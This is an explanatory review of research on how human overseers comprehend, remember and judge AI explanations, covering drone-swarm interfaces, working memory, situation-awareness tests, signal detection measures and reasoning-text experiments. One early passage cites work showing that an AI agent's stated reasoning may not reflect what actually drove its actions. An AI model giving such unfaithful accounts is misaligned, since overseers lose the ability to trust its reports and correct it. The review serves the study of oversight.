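# How human overseers understand and remember AI explanations

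## What an overseer needs from an explanation

A human overseer is responsible for watching what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. To help overseers, developers often build systems that supply explanations, which are accounts in words, numbers or pictures of why the system gave an output or took an action. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how well people understand and remember these explanations, and how well they can tell right ones from wrong ones. Few researchers have tested the memory of working overseers, so much of the evidence on memory comes from laboratory experiments that involve no AI.

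*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies an interface for a person who watches four small autonomous drones search for someone in danger. When a drone's camera software detects mist, the drone flies lower and slower so that its camera can still pick out a person, and a short message with the event and the action appears beside its icon on the map. A larger box can add the changes in height and speed and the video frames behind the decision. In one recorded mission, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person, and the drone began to follow it. Five of the seven drone specialists who watched accepted that a person was there.

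The overseer needs comprehension, memory and judgement. Comprehension is understanding an explanation well enough to say correctly what it implies about the system. For example, someone who comprehends the mist message can predict that another drone entering the mist will also descend. Memory matters once the message has gone, because the overseer still has to know which drone slowed down and will be behind with its share of the search. Judgement is deciding whether the explanation is right, for instance by opening the drone's video and finding no mist.

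An overseer can understand an explanation without noticing that it is false, or notice the error without remembering it later. For example, the message "Person detected, now tracking" is easy to understand but may be false. An overseer may catch the mistake on the video but forget half an hour later which drone made it.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation is accurate if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output, even if the output was wrong. In one of the drone scenarios, the software labelled a ball as a person. The message "person detected" accurately explained the drone's behaviour, because the drone was acting on that label, even though the decision was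 wrong.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The action may still have been good. An overseer who asks only whether the explanation makes sense therefore doesn't learn whether it is accurate or whether the action was good.

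### Why the overseer has to remember

Explanations do not stay in view. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent's reasoning, tool choices and changing plans as dense, lengthy, fast and spread over components that can change or disappear. Explanations also arrive at the same time. Participants in the drone study complained most often that things happened too fast, and supervisors of agents face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the human role as dividing limited attention among many agents that pursue goals for hours or days. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) adds that long unattended runs rule out the usual safeguard of having a person review each action before the agent carries it out.

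Overseers may discover an error long after the AI gave the explanation that could have exposed it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who oversee coding agents, and is some of the little evidence from people doing the job. The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. They seldom watched it work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. One developer did read and approve every line in serious projects, because colleagues in meetings make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how the code works, and he has to answer from memory. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, when participants mostly handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Longer runs leave more time between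 an agent's decision and someone asking about it.

A computer could store explanations so that the overseer doesn't have to remember them. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) uses the term "external memory" for information that people keep outside their own heads, in notes, in computers or in other people. How far external memory can replace the overseer's own depends on the work.

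*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example, in which AI tools predict flight paths and warn of collisions. Specialists who investigate a bad prediction afterwards can go through logs and replay the incident, but the controller on duty has to decide while the aircraft are in the air and has little time to search a log. Even an investigator must remember that something looked odd to know where to look.

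### The main kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in what a reader has to take in. The table shows six common kinds of explanation for the same case, in which an algorithm recommends that a landlord refuse an applicant who has no rental history. The case is adapted from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), and the wording and figures are invented.

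| Kind | What it gives the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input factor, showing how much it pushed the output up or down | "No rental history: +0.40 towards refusal. Income: −0.15." |
| Rule | The condition that leads to this output | "Refuse if rental history is under 12 months and there is no guarantor." |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the output | "With 12 months of rental history, the answer would have been yes." |
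| Example cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one | "Of the five most similar applicants, four fell behind with the rent." |
| Plain-language reason | A short statement of the cause in everyday words | "There is no record of this person paying rent on time." |
| Reasoning text | The step-by-step text a language model writes before its final answer | "The salary is steady. I find no earlier tenancy, so I cannot tell whether they pay on time..." |

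Attributions can also be pictures. Broniatowski describes a classifier that labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf. The attribution marked the snow in the background as the part of the image that had counted most. The explanation was true to the system and exposed a bad decision, which is what an overseer most wants an explanation to do.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match explanation methods to readers. They assign attributions to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, people affected by the decision, and people who use the output in their work, such as doctors and bankers. They base this on a reading of the literature, not on a test with overseers. It also leaves a gap for overseers, who may need to use the output as a doctor does and distrust it as an auditor does.

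### What memory does with an explanation

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Finley estimates that it holds about four chunks for roughly 15 to 20 seconds, or longer if the person keeps repeating the material. A chunk is a group of items that the person treats as one unit. Estimates vary with the method. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) recounts experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when the researchers prevented silent repetition.

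Psychologists also disagree about what the limit on working memory consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes two views. One is that memory has a fixed number of slots, and items beyond that number are lost. The other is that all items share one resource, so each new item makes memory of the rest less precise. The difference matters little in practice for an overseer with six messages on the screen, who will either forget some of them or remember all of them less precisely.

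People also lose track of which item belongs where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had participants remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, and in most of these errors they gave another word from the same list. They very rarely gave a word from outside it. If this carries over to drones, an overloaded overseer will seldom invent a mist warning but will quite often attach a real one to the wrong drone. This is only a prediction, because the study did not test overseers.

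Cognitive load is the share of working memory that a task takes up at a given moment. An explanation adds to it, since the overseer must read the text while remembering everything else. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person who approves an agent's steps has to keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, present state and past actions. Researchers often estimate load by asking people to rate their effort and time pressure, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did. These ratings measure how hard the work felt, which is only an indirect sign of how full working memory was.

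Anything an overseer remembers for more than about 20 seconds has to reach long-term memory. Encoding is the mental processing that stores what someone reads or hears there. Its success depends on what the reader does with the material, such as connecting it to things they already know or merely repeating it. Even recalling a message from five minutes ago depends on encoding. The time between studying an explanation and being tested on it is called the retention interval.

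Tests of an overseer's memory can measure recall or recognition. Recall means producing the content without seeing it, as in answering "Why did the second drone slow down?" Recognition means picking out previously seen content from among other items, as when an investigator shows the overseer four messages and asks which of them came up during the search. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other. Overseers need both abilities, because they use recall to answer a colleague's question in a meeting and recognition when they scroll through a log.

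According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Broniatowski applies to AI, people store two memories of what they take in, in parallel. One is a verbatim memory of the exact words or numbers, and the other is a gist memory of the general meaning. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* illustrates the theory with a farmer who has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. People soon forget the exact figures but remember for longer that he has more cows than dogs.

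In Broniatowski's medical example, a system estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. He suggests the gist is that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping. An experienced doctor may take the same figure to mean "better safe than sorry" and prescribe them. A person who understands the number could come away with either meaning.

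Relying on gist memory is a drawback for anyone who must later report a system's explanation. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* (2026) notes that people who rely on gist sometimes think they recognise sentences they never saw, because the meaning fits. In the same way, an overseer could sincerely remember a reason that fits the explanation but that the system never gave. The evidence for such false memories comes from laboratory studies using word lists and sentences.

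### Where explanations fit in effective oversight

An overseer who understands, remembers and judges well may still be unable to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what comes of it, which a broken stop button takes away;
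- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and to know which action would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can undermine;
- fitting intentions, which come down to wanting to reduce the risk.

They derived the list by argument, from philosophy, law, psychology and computer science, and did not test it in an experiment.

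Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) examined motivation in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by marking every answer again themselves, found that this could not work, and became frustrated. Some felt useless or bored. When asked what would help, they wanted a clear idea of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other people and with the AI. One participant said that having so little information about the system made it hard to stop grading and start overseeing. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas and did not measure whether better-informed overseers catch more errors.

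Control and knowledge also affect each other. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt less knowledgeable than those who did.

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and split oversight into monitoring and intervening. Intervening requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment. Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Explanations are part of monitoring, under epistemic access, but Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

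Their list of requirements for monitoring does not include memory, but the process they describe depends on it. They write that overseers accumulate evidence from one cue after another until there is enough to justify stepping in. An explanation that has left the screen can add to that evidence only if the overseer remembers it or knows where to find it.

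## How understanding and memory are measured

Researchers test whether people remember an explanation by taking it away and asking them about it. Comprehension is harder to test because people can repeat an explanation they can't use. Researchers therefore ask participants to predict the system's outputs or catch its mistakes, or just ask how well they feel they understand the system. According to *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), most of these measures of understanding have not been validated in experiments with people. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students or members of online panels, and hardly any oversee AI systems for a living.

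### Recall and recognition

In free recall, people report whatever they remember, without hints about the content. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), describes an experiment that used this method. Participants named aloud the features they remembered as relevant to the decision of a system that estimated a risk. Software transcribed their speech, and the researchers matched the words by hand to a list of ten variable names, allowing for small errors.

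Researchers need to count false entries as well as correct names, because otherwise they will overrate someone who lists every factor that a risk model might plausibly use. Scores also depend on how exact an answer has to be. In the landlord example, someone who says "the salary helped a little" has kept the gist of "Income: −0.15" but would fail a test of the exact figure.

In cued recall, the researcher supplies part of the content and asks for the rest. The second step of the same experiment was close to this. Participants saw all ten variables on a screen and moved each one left if it had lowered the risk estimate or right if it had raised it. Someone who remembers nothing would still get about five right by guessing. Common sense also helps, since most people would guess that smoking raises a health risk without reading the explanation. A comparison group that never saw the explanation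 would show how many answers people get right through guessing and common sense alone.

Some explanations consist mainly of numbers. For these, *Incremental XAI* (2024) used a task that mostly tests verbatim memory. Participants typed in the weight that an explanation gave each attribute of a house, and the researchers scored them by how far their answers were from the true weights.

In a recognition test, a researcher might show an overseer eight messages, four of which appeared during the search. An overseer who says yes to all eight will correctly accept the four real ones, so the score must account for new messages wrongly accepted. What the test measures also depends on the new messages. An overseer who remembers only the gist can reject messages about events that never happened, but rejecting reworded versions of real messages requires memory for the exact words. People usually score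 higher on recognition than on recall, so reporting only recognition may overstate what an overseer could tell a colleague unaided.

### Predicting what the system will do

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the AI system will output for a given input. In the simplest version, participants see the input together with the explanation, but many explanations nearly state the output. For example, if a feature attribution adds up to a strong "refuse", participants can read the answer from it without having to predict anything.

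Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each studied 16 cases with the system's outputs but no explanations, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They went back to the same 16 cases, this time with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two rounds:

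gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Subtracting the score people get without explanations matters because they can often predict a system quite well from examples alone. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants who had seen 20 reviews with the system's verdicts predicted new verdicts accurately before they saw any explanation, so a high score afterwards would have been poor evidence that the explanations worked.

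Hase and Bansal also had to stop participants from scoring well by doing the system's task themselves. One of their systems labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was right on about 81 per cent of them. A participant who ignored the system and labelled every review correctly would therefore have matched about 81 per cent of its outputs. The researchers chose test cases so that the system was wrong on half of them, which lowers that participant's score to 50 per cent.

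One study tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data. The only clear gain in this comparison came from LIME, a feature attribution method, on records of people whose income the system had to classify. LIME added about 11 percentage points to a baseline that averaged 71 per cent. On film reviews, the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, none distinguishable from zero. The uncertainty was at least 9 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

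Gains of this kind may also come partly from practice, because every participant studied the examples twice and the experiment had no group that restudied them without explanations. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. A low score in a forward test can therefore mean either that the explanation was unclear or that the participant forgot it.

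To separate understanding from forgetting, *Incremental XAI* asked participants to estimate the price that a system would predict for a new house, first without its explanation and then with it. The first estimate measures sustained understanding, which has to come from explanations of earlier houses. The second measures supported understanding. Because the outputs are prices, each estimate is scored by its absolute error. If the system predicts $336,000 and the participant says $300,000, the error is $36,000. Participants saw the system's actual prediction after every house, and the earlier explanations were only minutes old, so the test of sustained understanding was much easier than answering a colleague's question the next morning.

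*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the system's output and the explanation, then predicts what the system would do if the input were different. For example, they might predict what the landlord's algorithm would recommend if the applicant had 14 months of rental history. The explanation can stay in view, so memory plays little part. Hase and Bansal found that only explanations that pointed to a similar known case clearly improved results on this test, by about 10 points.

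Scores also depend on which changes the researcher asks about, since some are much easier to think through than others. For this reason, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares different sets of follow-up questions, with both people and language models making the predictions.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

Predicting single cases is a poor test for people who monitor a scene that changes from minute to minute. Researchers instead measure their situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes its use with pilots. The researcher freezes the flight simulator at a random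 moment, blanks all the displays and asks the pilot a set of questions. The pilot's score depends on how well the answers match the true state of the simulation at that moment.

A researcher could stop a simulated drone search in the same way and ask three questions:

- Which drone is flying lower than it was two minutes ago?
- Why did it descend?
- Which drone will finish its share of the search last?

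The first question is about perception, the second about comprehension and the third about projection, Endsley's word for anticipating what comes next. An explanation may help with one and not the others. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses SAGAT to test which levels explanations improve when people work alongside a machine. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), people from an online panel watched videos of a self-driving car in uncertain situations and answered one question per level after each freeze. They also rated their trust, satisfaction and workload.

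People cannot exaggerate their own awareness on SAGAT, because the answers are either right or wrong. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for the other tools it covered, but also found concerns about its usability. The freezes interrupt the task and are hard to build into real operations. Participants may also start to watch for whatever the last questions were about.

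Because the screen is blank, participants have to answer from memory, so a controller who sensibly leaves details on the display and looks them up when needed will score worse than one who memorises them. Some kinds of understanding are also hard to test with a quick question. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization* gives the example of a reward function, the formula that defines a system's goals. Asking which drone is lowest is easy, but it is much less obvious how to ask, during a freeze, whether someone understands the trade-offs the drones are making between goals.

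### Catching errors

The most direct test of oversight is to mix wrong outputs with right ones and see which ones the overseer flags. The percentage of correct decisions is a bad summary of the result because it depends on both how well the overseer can tell right from wrong and how readily they flag outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used signal detection theory to separate these two factors.

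The calculation starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of right outputs that they flag. The function Z turns each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two positions. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the overseer wants before flagging an output. The table applies the formulas to two invented overseers, each of whom checks 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones.

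| Illustrative example | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 14 of 20 (H = 0.70) | 10 of 20 (H = 0.50) |
| Right outputs flagged | 5 of 20 (F = 0.25) | 2 of 20 (F = 0.10) |
| Correct decisions | 29 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) | about 1.20 | about 1.28 |
| c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)] | about 0.08 | about 0.64 |

The two overseers distinguish errors from correct cases about equally well, and there are too few cases for the small difference in d′ to be meaningful. B is more reluctant to flag a case and misses ten errors, while A misses six. Reminding B of the consequences of a missed error would probably help more than a clearer explanation.

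Which criterion is better depends on the situation. Suppose that only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. At the same rates, A would catch 14 of them but also flag 245 sound outputs, while B would catch 10 and flag 98. A hospital might accept A's false alarms, but a team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might not. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that when people take advice from an AI, a neutral stance is best if the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and leaning towards accepting the advice is better if the AI is more accurate.

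Papers differ on what counts as the signal, which can reverse the meaning of the criterion, c. A positive c means reluctance to flag an output for A and B, but a tendency to reject the AI's recommendations in *Beyond AI advice*. A reader who compares values of c without checking the definitions could mistake a suspicious overseer for a trusting one.

The formulas also fail when someone flags all of the errors or none of the sound outputs, because Z of 1 or 0 is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For example, 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or about 0.98.

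Changes in the criterion can go unnoticed when researchers look only at accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people from a British online panel to decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Most had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI help, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people without AI help. Because the signal was the theme, the experiment measured how readily people reported a theme and did not directly measure how readily they would flag a faulty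 AI.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that oversee other AI output. Its two rival predictions are that longer records of an AI's steps might lower sensitivity, because a thorough-looking record makes errors harder to spot, or might shift the criterion, because more steps invite more doubt. Accuracy alone could not distinguish between these effects.

Even a good d′ does not show why the overseer objected. Someone can reject a wrong diagnosis because of a detail unrelated to the error. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a "glitch detector" task that gets closer to the reason by asking people to point out what seems wrong in an explanation. The researcher has to plant the faults beforehand, and planted faults tend to be more common than real ones. Participants who know they are looking for faults are also more alert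 than an overseer doing routine work.

### Explaining it back, and ratings

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend having people explain the system in their own words. The researcher breaks an expert's explanation into its parts and counts how many appear in the participant's. Their example explanation, of a car's cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements. A participant who gives three of the six statements scores 50 per cent for completeness. If participants explain the system from memory, the method also tests recall, giving credit for meaning rather than exact wording. Scoring takes time, and the method favours people who are good at explaining things aloud.

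Because this is slow, many studies use questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues propose a satisfaction scale with seven statements, such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail", each rated from 1 to 5. Researchers who did not build the system are meant to use a separate checklist to assess the quality of an explanation. The trust scale has eight statements, including "I am wary of the [tool]". High trust from an overseer is a good sign only if the system deserves it.

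The weakness of ratings is that people often overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that someone can feel satisfied with an explanation while understanding the system only partly or wrongly. Hase and Bansal tested this by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not indicate who would later predict the system correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, which is compatible with no relationship.

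Ratings of situation awareness can also rise without any gain in understanding. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) compares SAGAT with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate ten aspects of their experience after the task. The score is U − (D − S), where U is how well they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much attention they had to give. An overseer who reports U = 12, D = 15 and S = 18 scores 15. If D falls to 8 on a quieter shift and U and S stay the same, the score rises to 22. Workload ratings are simpler, but they measure only how hard the work felt.

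Measurements of people, such as comprehension or memory tests, cannot show whether an explanation accurately describes the AI system. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this accuracy from how understandable an explanation seems and how useful it is to someone with a goal. Testing accuracy requires experiments on the model, such as changing the part of the input described as decisive in the explanation.

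### Two experiments with plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared these measures with performance on a real decision. In the proxy task, participants predicted what the AI would say, and in the actual task they made the decision themselves with its help. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates.

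The explanations came in two forms, and each participant who received explanations saw both. One form showed four photographs of similar plates for which the AI had fat-content data, and left people to draw their own conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, either form could reveal the error, for example by listing avocado and bacon for a plate with apples and beets, or by showing photographs of sweet potato fries as similar to a plate of churros.

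In the proxy experiment, 183 American adults from an online panel were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time with both forms of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed example photographs (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5), and 62 per cent preferred that version. A developer relying on this experiment would have chosen the photographs, mainly because people liked them.

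In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. They were right 46 per cent of the time without any AI, 68 per cent with a recommendation alone, and 74 per cent with a recommendation and an explanation. This time people preferred the ingredient lists. They trusted that version more (3.68 against 3.44), and 68 per cent found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw example photographs were right 63 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for those who saw ingredient lists. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference.

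A developer who followed people's preferences in the second experiment would therefore have picked the form that let more errors through. Self-rated understanding was about the same for both forms, so it would not have helped. The proxy task had not shown the difference either, because participants predicted the AI equally badly with both forms when its explanations were wrong (40 and 41 per cent).

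Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is effort. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanations, and they favoured the ones that took less thought. When they could just accept the recommendation, they may not have bothered to check the ingredients. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so studies that ask overseers to narrate their work may overestimate how much attention they normally pay.

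The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The two tasks differed in more than the question, since only the proxy group knew the true fat content. Neither task involved supervising a system over time. Still, the reversal in preferences is hard to dismiss, and the gap in catching errors is the most important result for oversight.

### Language models in place of people

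Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and other teams often struggle to reproduce them, so researchers have started to use language models as participants instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies to test whether the models would rank types of explanation in the same order as people had. In one of the original studies, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels from different kinds of explanation, and in another, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model. Kenny and colleagues measured the agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, 0 no relationship and −1 a reversed order.

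The average across models and studies was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. That is useful for weeding out weak designs before testing the rest on people, as Kenny and colleagues suggest. But it is weaker evidence than it may look, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so a model answering at random would match the human order about one time in six. Some of the human differences were also small. In the blood alcohol study, the three groups scored 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent. A matching order also doesn't show how large the benefit would be for people.

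Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem with using language models for forward simulation, which is that they can sometimes predict a system's outputs well without an explanation. In their experiments, language models predicted the outputs of a separate text classifier. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that classified every text correctly would have scored 50 per cent. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 per cent after seeing only the task description and category names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour. That requires a simulator to share at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved scores only a little for three of the four simulators, and the fourth did not show even that pattern.

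Poché and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the simulator mostly solves the task itself, and its answers resemble the system's because the two tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. They don't conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations altogether. Explanations did help more on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder.

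Hiding the category names does not reliably fix this. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the simulator has to learn from the explanations what Class 0 means, so an explanation can score well just by revealing the label. The researchers tested a deliberately empty explanation that only named the original category, and it scored higher than every real explanation method. They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind as a check, using more cases in which the system makes mistakes, and running several different simulators.

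Simulated participants are of little use for studying memory. Where human participants had studied examples before a test, Kenny and colleagues put examples into the model's prompt, and Poché and colleagues likewise gave simulators the explanations and the test questions together. The model can consult all of this material while answering, but a person who read it earlier has to remember it. Only tests on people can measure how much they forget over time.

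## How overseers understand and judge an explanation they are reading

People use explanations to build a mental model, a picture of how the system behaves. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) divides this process into three stages. People notice what the system responds to, combine what they noticed into an idea they can hold in mind, and apply that idea to new cases. Someone who reads several explanations from the landlord's algorithm might notice that they keep mentioning rental history, conclude that the algorithm refuses applicants without any, and predict that it will refuse a student looking for a first flat.

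A mental model can be useful without matching how the system works internally. Most people can set a refrigerator's temperature without knowing how it cools. Similarly, an overseer can handle routine cases with a rough model, but Popowski and colleagues point out that detecting errors often takes some understanding of the internals.

Each stage can fail while the explanation is still on the screen. The evidence comes from students, members of online panels and other AI users. None of the experiments was designed to test people who oversee AI for a living.

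### How people read scores

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions, such as whether it would label a wine as high or low quality. The students saw five attributes of each wine, including its alcohol and sulphates. In some rounds they also saw feature attributions, and in others simpler importance scores, which show how strongly each attribute supported the AI's decision but leave out whatever counted against it.

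Everyone who saw attributions settled on adding up the bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total, often looking only at the longest bars. In the landlord example, +0.40 for the missing rental history and −0.15 for income add up to +0.25, so the reader predicts a refusal. This method works well, but it is close to reading the answer off the screen.

People who were shown importance scores used a mixture of methods. The researchers gave the same kind of task to 335 people from an online panel and estimated how many used each method. The table lists the methods from most to least accurate, although the middle two did worse on the wine data than their place in the table suggests. The shares vary because the researchers used three datasets.

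| Method with importance scores | What the reader does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Guesses from earlier cases which way each attribute pushes, then adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Matching on key attributes | Picks the attributes with the highest scores and recalls earlier cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Matching on the scores | Compares only the pattern of scores and ignores the wine's actual values | 3–7% |
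| Ignoring the scores | Relies on a few attributes that seem to matter in general | 22–35% |

Matching on the scores is a mistake because an attribute's score depends on its value. One student predicted the same label whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol, without considering whether the wine had much or little of either. Another stopped using the scores after finding that they sometimes led to wrong answers.

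The estimates come from a cognitive model, a computer simulation of how a person thinks through the task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a version of the model for each method and matched each person to the version that best fitted their answers. Most versions predict by comparing the new case with remembered ones. The weight of a remembered case is

weight = e^(−α·d + A), where A = −λ ln(t)

Here d is the difference between the remembered case and the new one, and t is the time since the person saw the remembered case. The parameter α sets how fast the weight falls as the cases become less alike. The researchers fixed the forgetting rate λ at 0.5. This makes e^A equal to 1/√t, so a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. If A drops below a threshold, the model treats the case as forgotten.

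If a reader remembers two refused applicants, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and an accepted one with a weight of 0.3, the model predicts a refusal with a probability of 0.7 ÷ 1.0, or 70 per cent. On this account, memory affects how people read importance scores even while the scores are in view, because a score without a direction means little until the reader compares it with earlier cases.

The simulation reproduced the average human results closely, but the evidence that individuals used these methods is weaker. Random guessing best described about 14 per cent of people. CoAX matched people's answers more closely than three general-purpose machine-learning models did, but when the comparison penalised extra parameters, two of the three did better than CoAX for people who saw attributions. Another 165 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so weaker readers may use methods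 that the study missed.

Removing the attributions made people less consistent. Between 32 and 65 per cent still seemed to add up scores they remembered or guessed, and the rest relied instead on a few favourite attributes.

### Following the steps of reasoning text

Reasoning text looks easier to follow than a set of scores because it resembles a person working through a problem, and readers tend to assume that each step leads to the next. In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

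They used reasoning text that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving 15 primary-school maths problems. To find out which sentences mattered, they ran an experiment on the models:

1. They split the text into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target again from the shortened text.
3. A language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 1 to 10.

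The researchers turned off randomness in the models' output and used the same hardware throughout, so only the deletion could cause a difference. They counted a deleted sentence as crucial if the target changed a lot.

Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a maths problem, the reasoning text up to the target sentence, and four earlier sentences to choose from, exactly one of which was crucial. As a hint, participants also saw how the model would have begun the target sentence if the crucial one had been missing.

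One problem asks what percentage of a class of 20 dancers take hip-hop, given that 20 per cent take contemporary dance and a quarter of the others take jazz. The target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." The options were the size of the class, the calculation that four people take contemporary dance, the subtraction that leaves 16, and "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The last option was correct because, without it, the model began multiplying 16 by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, which gives the same answer. At least half of the participants chose correctly.

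Across all the questions, participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent and the worst 12 per cent. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40 per cent of those questions. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions, because ten correct answers make 40 per cent and eleven make 44.

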